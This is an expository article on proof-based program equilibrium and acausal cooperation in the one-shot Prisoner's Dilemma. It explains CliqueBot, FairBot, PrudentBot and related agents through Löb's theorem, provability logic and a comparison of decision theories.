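# Proof-based acausal influence: how agents that prove facts about one another can affect each other without simulation

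## Programs that read each other, and influence without a causal path

Acausal influence occurs when one agent's action affects another's without a causal path from the first to the second. It can arise when the second agent acts on a fact about the first, and one way to learn such a fact is to prove it formally. Decision theory and game theory study this influence using tools from mathematical logic. In the standard example, two computer programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cannot communicate, but each has the other's source code, which specifies everything the other program does.

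Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The first number in each cell goes to the first player.

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than -1 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more whatever the other player does, game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. Two players who both follow this reasoning earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player gains by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) derives the same result for any payoffs in the same order.

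Even a player who knew for certain what the other was about to do would defect, because D is the better reply to both moves. The incentives change when a player's move can depend on the opponent's code.

### The program game

In a program game, the players submit programs instead of moves. Each program runs with the other's source code as its input and outputs C or D, and the players collect the payoffs for that pair of moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states two conditions. Every program must halt, or the rules must assign a default move, such as D, to any program that doesn't. Each program must have access to its own source code, which is only a convenience, since a programmer can always write a program that reproduces its own text.

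*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined the solution concept that most later work uses. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz had internet agents in mind, such as the proxies that bid for users on eBay, and built on John von Neumann's point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

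His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses both roles. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is stable even in a game with one round and no reputations to protect. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work that predates his, by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

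The program game adds good equilibria without removing the bad one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes, programs that ignore their input and play the same moves are also in equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium, since no program earns more than 0 against either.

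There are many others in between. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can deliver any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomizing, provided that each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates three times in four. The first then averages 1.25 and the second 2.25. Two programs can enforce this bargain as CliqueBot does, by playing their assigned parts if their texts match and defecting otherwise. The first player gets less than the second, but would get no more than 0 by submitting a different program. So the ability to read code makes cooperation possible but does not determine which bargain the designers will reach.

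CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts. If one of the two files has an extra space, each program finds a mismatch, so both defect and both players get 0. Oesterheld gave a second example in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing by any ordinary standard, but they defect against each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the same problem arises from a stray comment in the code, or when two programmers work in different languages. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text to submit, but those who write their programs separately are unlikely to match character for character.

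A designer could give CliqueBot a list of approved opponents, but Barasz and colleagues found this inelegant because people would have to do all the reasoning about who belongs on the list before the game starts. The designer wants to test whether an opponent will cooperate with the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two ways to check this. One is simulation, in which a program runs the opponent's code and observes the output. The other is to look for a proof, as FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

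### What it means to prove something about a program

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

Arithmetic can express claims about software. A program's text is a string of symbols, and a fixed code turns any such string into a number. Logicians have also shown that every computable function has a matching formula in PA that links each input to the right output. "Program X, given the code of program Y, outputs C" therefore becomes a sentence about numbers, which PA may or may not prove. This works whatever programming languages X and Y are written in.

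A computer can check a formal proof mechanically by confirming that each line obeys the rules, but finding a proof is harder. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) assumes a brute-force method, in which an agent goes through every string of characters up to a maximum length, in alphabetical order, and checks whether each one is a proof of the desired statement. This method is impractical, but it gives "search for a proof" an exact meaning, because the search always finds a proof if one exists within the length limit.

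DefectBot is a program that ignores its input and returns D. Its one line of code is enough to prove that it defects against a given opponent. The opponent's code can be any length, because the proof doesn't depend on what that code does.

An agent can rely on a proof only if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Suppose a program cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. If the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate, so the program can never end up with −1. Critch and colleagues use this argument to prove that such a program is unexploitable, and it requires no other facts about the opponent. An unsound system removes the guarantee, because the program might prove that its opponent cooperates when it actually defects.

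Programs that reason about each other's proofs need a way to express provability within the system itself. The sentence □P, written in the system's language, means "P has a proof". Since proofs, like programs, have code numbers, □P is another claim about numbers, namely that some number encodes a proof of P. With a subscript, □ₖP means that P has a proof of length at most k. Critch measures length in characters rather than lines, so a proof with a few very long lines still counts as long.

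If P is the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with CliqueBot", then P is about what a program does, while □P is about whether P has a proof. "□P implies P" means "if P has a proof, then P is true". If the system is sound, every sentence of this form is true, but the system can't necessarily prove them all.

Not every true statement has a proof, and some have only proofs that are too long for a given agent to find. DefectBot defects, for example, but Critch and colleagues point out that no proof of this fits into ten characters, so an agent that considers only proofs that short will find none. A limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, is ample.

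Other true statements have no proof in PA of any length. Barasz and colleagues give the example "PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates". If PA is consistent, this statement is true, because PA proves that DefectBot defects. But PA cannot prove the statement. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates", so PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that it contains no such proof. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger system that adds the consistency of PA as an axiom proves the statement easily.

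If an agent searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and finds none, it has not proved that the opponent will defect. The opponent may still cooperate, but this may be unprovable in the agent's formal system, or the proof may be too long to write out in the time available. The agent still has to act, so its code must specify an action for when the search fails.

### Choosing a program and choosing an action

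Someone who submits CliqueBot affects what the opposing program does through ordinary causation. The text travels to the other machine, the opposing program reads it, and the output depends on what it read. If the designer replaces CliqueBot with DefectBot before the deadline, an opposing CliqueBot will defect. Critch and colleagues therefore separate the game that the designers play, with programs as the options, from the game that the programs play, with C and D as the options. A designer who cares only about consequences has good reason to answer CliqueBot with CliqueBot.

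The running program, by contrast, computes its move after the code has been exchanged. Critch imagines two FairBots, each with a limit on the length of the proofs it considers, running on computers in separate rooms and set to print their answers at the same moment. The first finds a proof that the second will cooperate, and decides on C before the second has printed anything. What the second program prints can't affect the first. It seems, then, that the second would do better to print D and get 3 instead of 2.

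Critch replies that no program can reach this outcome. The first FairBot prints C only if it has a proof that its opponent prints C, and if the proof system is sound, such a proof exists only if the opponent does print C. If the second program printed D instead, no such proof would exist, and the first program would print D as well. The first program's action therefore depends on the second's, though no signal runs from the second program's action to the first program. This dependence is what people mean by acausal influence.

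CliqueBot is a poorer example of acausal influence because it responds to the opponent's text without working out what that text will do. It would defect against a program that always cooperates if that program's spacing differed from its own. A program that acts on proofs responds to a statement about the opponent's action, and any opponent's text that makes the statement provable will produce the same response.

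A sceptic can object to the word "influence" because the proof in one room and the letter printed in the other both trace back to the same source code, which existed before either. On this view, the two are correlated because they have a common cause, like two clocks from the same factory. That is a fair description of the physics and is consistent with Critch's argument, but it leaves open how an agent should weigh its options when it knows that the correlation holds. This question arises for an agent that chooses by comparing what would follow from each alternative, but not for CliqueBot, which, as Filan observed, follows a hard-coded rule and calculates no expected payoffs.

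### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Philosophers have argued about such comparisons since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The contents are now fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, but agents who take only the opaque box nearly always get the $1,000,000.

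The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar players has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Each player's move is evidence of the other's move without causing it, just as the choice of boxes is evidence of the prediction. Barasz and colleagues make this comparison for programs that exchange source code, since each program is in effect the other's predictor. The philosophers Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, however, have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways.

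Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it causes. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. The agent's action has no effect on p, so the agent treats p as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and defecting is worth 3p, so defecting is better by one point whatever p is, even against an exact copy of the agent. By the same reasoning, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

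Causal theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. Some concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time, although the act itself remains irrational. The same reasoning applies well to the program game. A causal decision theorist can submit a program that cooperates, because submitting it has good effects, and still maintain that the program would do better to print D when it runs.

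Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the other player's move given one's own. Suppose the two moves match with probability q. Cooperating is worth 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3(1 − q), so the theory recommends cooperating when q exceeds two thirds. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mentions an opponent that matches one's move 90% of the time. Against that opponent, cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 0.3. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

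The usual objection to evidential decision theory is that it favors actions that are good news over actions that have good results. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a perfect predictor finds out whether a scandal is about to cost an agent $150 million. The predictor then writes to the agent, explaining the scheme and asking for $100 million, in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays. Paying does not prevent a scandal, and the agent's willingness to pay gives the predictor a reason to send the letter.

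Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, changes the causal approach in two ways. First, the agent chooses the best overall policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and follows it even when recalculating after an observation would favour a different action. Second, the agent evaluates each option by supposing that its *algorithm* has a certain output, so that everything that depends on that output varies with it, including a copy's move or an accurate prediction. Against a copy, the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, since the outcomes worth 3 and −1 would require one algorithm to give two different answers.

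Of the three theories, only this one has agents reason directly about the logical link between programs, but Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody had made that reasoning fully precise. A deterministic program has exactly one output for a given input. Asking what would happen if it had a different output therefore means supposing a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

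## How two programs that each wait for a proof come to cooperate

FairBot avoids the problem of impossible suppositions because it never compares its two actions. It only searches PA for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, then acts on the result.

FairBot's move is easy to work out against some opponents. DefectBot never cooperates, so if PA is sound, PA cannot prove that it does, and FairBot defects. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, which PA can prove from the program's one line of code, so FairBot cooperates.

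A match between two copies of FairBot is harder to analyze, but PA does prove that both cooperate. Each copy cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so trying to build the proof by tracing the code leads in a circle. Duclaux and colleagues note that one might therefore expect both copies to defect, since no finite proof can contain an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, finds it deeply surprising that a proof exists.

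The code alone allows both cooperation and defection. If PA proves that the copies cooperate, they cooperate, and the proof is correct. If PA has no such proof, they defect, which also involves no contradiction. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that PA does prove cooperation, so the copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues published his argument, which rests on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

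A program that searched through proofs of every length would never stop if there was no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues therefore simplify the argument by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, which is true of an opponent if FairBot cooperates with it and false otherwise. To run as an actual program, FairBot needs a limit on proof length, and Critch showed that two copies still cooperate if the limit is large enough.

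### Löb's theorem

Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in PA" and showed that PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that amounts to "this sentence has a proof in PA". H is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't, and neither possibility is contradictory. The two FairBots present the same puzzle, with "the copies cooperate" in place of H.

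Martin Löb answered three years later that H does have a proof. His general result, with the arrow standing for "implies", is:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

"PA proves P" is a claim we make about PA from outside, whereas □P is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear in a proof. The theorem's condition therefore concerns what PA proves about its own proofs, and our confidence that PA is sound doesn't satisfy it.

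Löb showed that PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P. For example, PA does not prove "if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates", although the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes Löb's result as surprising. Since everything PA proves is true, one might expect PA to prove the implication for every sentence P.

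The proof of the theorem uses three facts about □:

- **Necessitation.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. A computer can check any given proof, and PA can reproduce the steps of the check.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, one can join them and add Q as the last line.
- **Internal necessitation.** PA proves □P → □□P. In other words, PA can carry out the reasoning behind necessitation for itself. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, puts the full argument at about a dozen pages.

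The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, Gödel's diagonal lemma provides a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Löb's argument uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S has a proof, then P". The textbook's derivation then takes twelve lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
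| 1 | S ↔ (□S → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → P) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → P)) | Necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → P) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □P) | Distribution, from line 4 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | Internal necessitation |
| 7 | □S → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | The theorem's assumption |
| 9 | □S → P | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Lines 1 and 9 |
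| 11 | □S | Necessitation, from line 10 |
| 12 | P | Lines 9 and 11 |

Suppose that S has a proof. S is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P", so that conditional has a proof as well. The statement that S has a proof is also provable, because PA can check the proof of S. Together these give a proof of P, and by the theorem's assumption, P follows. So if S has a proof, then P. But that conditional is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S, and since S has a proof, P follows.

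The textbook compares this with a mock proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. That reasoning proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because PA cannot express "is true" for its own sentences. It can express only "has a proof", and the derivation needs line 8 to get from □P to P. If PA does not prove □P → P, the derivation stops at line 7.

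Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to "PA is consistent". If PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥, and so be inconsistent.

### Applying the theorem to FairBot

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot's search finds it and FairBot cooperates, which makes P true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P itself, so each copy finds a proof of P and both cooperate.

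PA usually cannot prove □P → P for a sentence P that it hasn't already proved, because that would mean establishing its own reliability. For FairBot, however, the implication holds because the program's code makes P true whenever P has a proof. The twelve-line proof also avoids the regress because it never traces one program's search into the other's. It starts instead from S, which here amounts to "if S has a proof, then FairBot cooperates with itself".

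Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, for example because two programmers wrote them separately. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The code gives A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. From these, PA proves that if A and B are both provable, then both are true. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and therefore, by Löb's theorem, "A and B".

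Barasz and colleagues call this robust cooperation. The two FairBots may use different programming languages and different ways of coding text as numbers, differences that would make two CliqueBots defect. The FairBots may even search for proofs in different systems, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough to carry out the argument. An older argument for cooperating in a single round, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, relied on the players being alike, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. Each FairBot needs only a rule that makes it cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

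Researchers have since found shorter proofs of the same kind of result. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, for example, favors a variant of FairBot that relies on Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem.

### Why FairBot is safe to submit

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, so it cannot be exploited as long as PA is sound, and a pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) splits the argument for this into two parts. The programs must reach cooperation, which Löb's theorem guarantees, and neither player can stand to gain by switching to another program. A player who switches gets at most 2 if the new program cooperates and 0 if it defects, which is no better than the 2 each player gets when both submit FairBot.

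Soundness is necessary for the second part but not the first. If PA is consistent, then adding an axiom stating that PA is *in*consistent gives a system that is also consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but the new axiom is false. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using this system would still cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, even though the two systems contradict each other. This is because the argument needs only PA, which both systems include.

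However, a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 can exploit the FairBot with the false axiom. The axiom implies that PA proves everything, including 0 = 1, so FairBot proves that this opponent cooperates, and therefore cooperates. The opponent finds no proof of 0 = 1 and defects.

### Searching for the right outcome

Löb's theorem works the same way whether P is good or bad for the players. Duclaux and colleagues' CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. It looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default.

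Two CupodBots defect against each other. Let Q be "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". If Q has a proof, CupodBot finds it and defects, so PA proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The same reasoning shows that two FairBots cooperate, but each CupodBot gets 0 instead of the 2 that each FairBot gets.

Duclaux and colleagues reach the same conclusion by swapping the labels C and D. Swapping them throughout DUPOC, which is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it considers, produces CupodBot. Neither the programs nor the proof system refers to payoffs, so the swap also turns every proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other. Since two copies of DUPOC cooperate when the limit is large, two copies of CupodBot with the same limit defect.

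The same symmetry determines what happens when DUPOC plays CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell left as an open question in 2022. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into its opponent, so the two must play opposite moves. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates alone. It must defect and get 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for every limit on proof length, provided that both programs use the same limit.

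A designer therefore has to choose which outcome to make self-fulfilling. Each program takes an action if it proves that its opponent will take the same action, and in both cases the proof exists because of this rule. Barasz and colleagues attribute the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection to FairBot's "positive criterion for action", meaning that it needs a proof to cooperate.

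### FairBot's weakness and PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, though it could get 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that people would readily defect in many real situations that amount to playing against a CooperateBot. They say it is too tempting to anthropomorphize the programs, as some readers may do if they see FairBot's cooperation as decent behavior toward a trusting opponent.

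The paper gives the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. Staying home protects other people. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a form that puts its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With the payoffs written out the right way, the person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks this is a reason to go out and spread the virus in return for its cooperation. The example is admittedly facetious, but many things in the world don't respond to anyone's predictions, and an agent that treated them all as partners would lose out.

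PrudentBot is their improvement. It cooperates with X if two statements have proofs, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The check against DefectBot tests whether X's cooperation depends on what it can prove about its opponent. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

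Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

A program that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot must consider how its opponent acts toward some third party, such as DefectBot. Suppose instead that a program X bases its move only on which statements about its opponent's reply to X have proofs, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates, and PA can prove that too. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X cannot tell the two opponents apart and cooperates with both.

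### Working out a match level by level

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements are provable. These statements describe how the opponent acts against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The agent's formula can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", but it can mention the opponent's action only inside a □. FairBot's formula is □(X cooperates with FairBot). PrudentBot's is □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot). The condition "if PA is consistent" has the same effect as searching in PA+1.

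CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues show that modal agents treat any two opponents alike if PA proves that they always make the same moves, but CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently if their texts differ.

Finding out how two modal agents will play does not require searching for a proof. Logicians evaluate formulas with □ using possible worlds, which are alternative settings in which a sentence can be true or false. For matches between modal agents, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* arranges these worlds in a line, as levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level.

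Level 0 has nothing below it, so every sentence that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. Level 0 therefore represents a possibility that PA cannot rule out. At level 1 and above, □⊥ is false. PA proves a statement about a match if the statement is true at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it is true from level 1 upward.

A modal agent's formula mentions the opponent's action only inside a □, so its move at each level depends only on the moves at lower levels. One can therefore work out the moves in order, starting at level 0. The moves must eventually stop changing. As the level rises, □P can change from true to false but never back, because once P fails at some level, □P is false at every higher level. Each formula contains finitely many □s, so it can change only finitely many times. The agent's actual move is the one on which its formula settles.

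The calculation for two FairBots takes one step. At level 0 each proof search counts as successful, so both cooperate. At level 1 the searches succeed because both cooperated at level 0, so both cooperate again, and the same happens at every higher level. Two CupodBots also start with successful searches, but they defect when their searches succeed, so they defect at every level.

The table shows a match between FairBot and PrudentBot. The first two columns after the level contain what PrudentBot's second check requires.

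| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | "If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | True | C | C |
| 1 | D | True | C | C |
| 2 | D | True | C | C |
| 3 and above | D | True | C | C |

At level 0 every proof search counts as successful, so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other. The conditional in the next column is true because "PA is consistent" is false at that level. At level 1 FairBot defects against DefectBot, since DefectBot defected at level 0. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot cooperated with it at level 0 and the conditional was true there. FairBot also cooperates with PrudentBot. Nothing changes at higher levels, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate in the actual match.

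The first row shows why PrudentBot's second check needs the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore false at level 0, and it is provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA instead, it would defect against FairBot at level 1, because FairBot cooperated with DefectBot at level 0. FairBot would therefore defect at level 2, and both would defect at every level after that. This weaker PrudentBot would also defect against itself, for the same reason. Barasz and colleagues note that the second check can safely use a system much stronger than PA+1. This lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents, and the first check still keeps it unexploitable.

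PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot takes longer to settle. At levels 0 and 1 PrudentBot cooperates, because PA+1 might be inconsistent and so might prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. From level 2 upward PrudentBot defects, so PA+2 proves that it defects against CooperateBot, but PA+1 does not.

This method is reliable because of a theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple logic of □, called GL after Gödel and Löb, captures every general principle about provability that PA can prove and that □ and the ordinary connectives can express. GL is decidable, meaning that a program can determine for every sentence in its language whether GL proves it, while no program can do this for PA. Barasz and colleagues used GL's decidability to write a program that calculates the result of a match from the two agents' formulas.

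Other researchers have checked parts of the theory in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Duclaux and colleagues credit Berns (2026) with doing this for modal agents. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives machine-checked results for matches between nine programs whose proof searches have limits.

### Why there is no best program

No program, including PrudentBot or any improvement on it, can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with all other programs. X then gets at most 0, while a different program could get 3.

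Modal agents cannot recognize X by its text, as that opponent does, but Barasz and colleagues still found three obstacles to a best program among them. One is that if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which makes the mistake of cooperating with DefectBot, and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which rightly defect against DefectBot.

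Another obstacle is that an agent that no modal agent can exploit may still be exploited by other programs. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. Modal agents treat JustBot exactly as they treat FairBot, so none can exploit it. But a program that compares texts can cooperate with FairBot and defect against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with the program and gets −1 when it defects.

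The last obstacle is opponents that are slow to cooperate. Version K of WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K. Above that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier level from K onward. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level. If K is higher than that level, WaitFairBot has behaved exactly like DefectBot so far, so the agent is already defecting when WaitFairBot begins to check. WaitFairBot then defects too, and the two never cooperate. PrudentBot can handle some complicated opponents by strengthening its proof system, but no single modal agent that defects against DefectBot can cooperate with every version of WaitFairBot.

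Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some programs ignore predictions about their opponents, and others respond to them sensibly, but a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They had no formal version of this argument and left open whether some weaker standard of optimality might work.

Modal agents can do worse in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* considers matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Every modal agent's move settles after finitely many levels, so for any finite collection of these agents, another modal agent can wait until their moves settle and beat them all. Players who choose among modal agents at random therefore have no equilibrium, although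 one exists if the agents themselves can randomize.

Programs that wait for proofs can fail to cooperate when a game has several good outcomes. Suppose two players can divide a prize in either of two ways, both better for each player than getting nothing. Each submits a program that plays its part in a division only if it proves that the other program will play its part too. If both programs look for proofs about the same division, Löb's theorem implies that they will find them, but if each looks for a proof about the division that favors its own designer, neither finds one and both fall back on their default moves.

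## Shorter proofs of cooperation that do not need Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program can instead look for a proof that its own move implies a particular move by its opponent. Critch and colleagues' example is CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It searches for a proof of that implication and defects if it finds none.

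That statement is trivial when the opponent is an exact copy. Both programs have the same text and read the same text, so "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are the same sentence, p. CIMCIC then needs only a proof of p → p, which is very short in any ordinary proof system, so both copies cooperate. Critch and colleagues mention the worry that two such programs might end up in a stand-off, each ready to cooperate if the other will. They rule this out with a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths, but exact copies need only the proof of p → p.

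Now suppose the second programmer adds comments, renames the variables or uses another language. The two moves are then separate sentences, A for the first program's cooperation and B for the second's, and the code gives:

> A ↔ □(A → B)
>
> B ↔ □(B → A)

The programs still cooperate, by a short argument whose main step comes from *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023). If A is true, the first program has found a proof, and PA can check that proof and so prove that the program cooperates. So A implies □A. If A is provable, then so is B → A, because an implication follows from its conclusion, and the second program therefore cooperates. Together these steps prove A → B. The first program finds that proof and cooperates, and since A → B, the second cooperates too. The exact text of the two programs doesn't matter, as long as PA can verify that each follows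 its rule.

CIMCIC is also unexploitable. Duclaux and colleagues point out that it cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's. In a sound system that implication is true, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too.

With no limit on proof length, CIMCIC, like FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does. If B is provable, then A → B is provable, so CIMCIC cooperates. Conversely, if CIMCIC cooperates, then both A → B and A are provable, and so is B. Like FairBot, CIMCIC cooperates with CooperateBot and misses the chance to earn 3 by defecting.

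### The trouble with "if"

In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. "If I cooperate, DefectBot cooperates" is therefore true when CIMCIC plays DefectBot, because CIMCIC defects. But CIMCIC can't prove it. A proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, which would make the statement false, and a sound system can't prove false statements. "CIMCIC defects against DefectBot" is in effect Gödel's sentence, since it is true exactly when it has no proof.

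A similar program, DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent"), does fall into the trap. It is meant to defect against opponents that would exploit it, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is large enough. This contradicts Critch and colleagues' statement that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let p be "DIMCID defects". A proof of p also proves that DIMCID doesn't cooperate, which implies "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID finds the proof of this implication and defects. So □p → p, and by Löb's theorem PA proves p. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code. It doesn't carry over to CIMCIC, because a proof that CIMCIC won't cooperate would lead it to cooperate. The result also shows that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other, which Critch and colleagues had left open.

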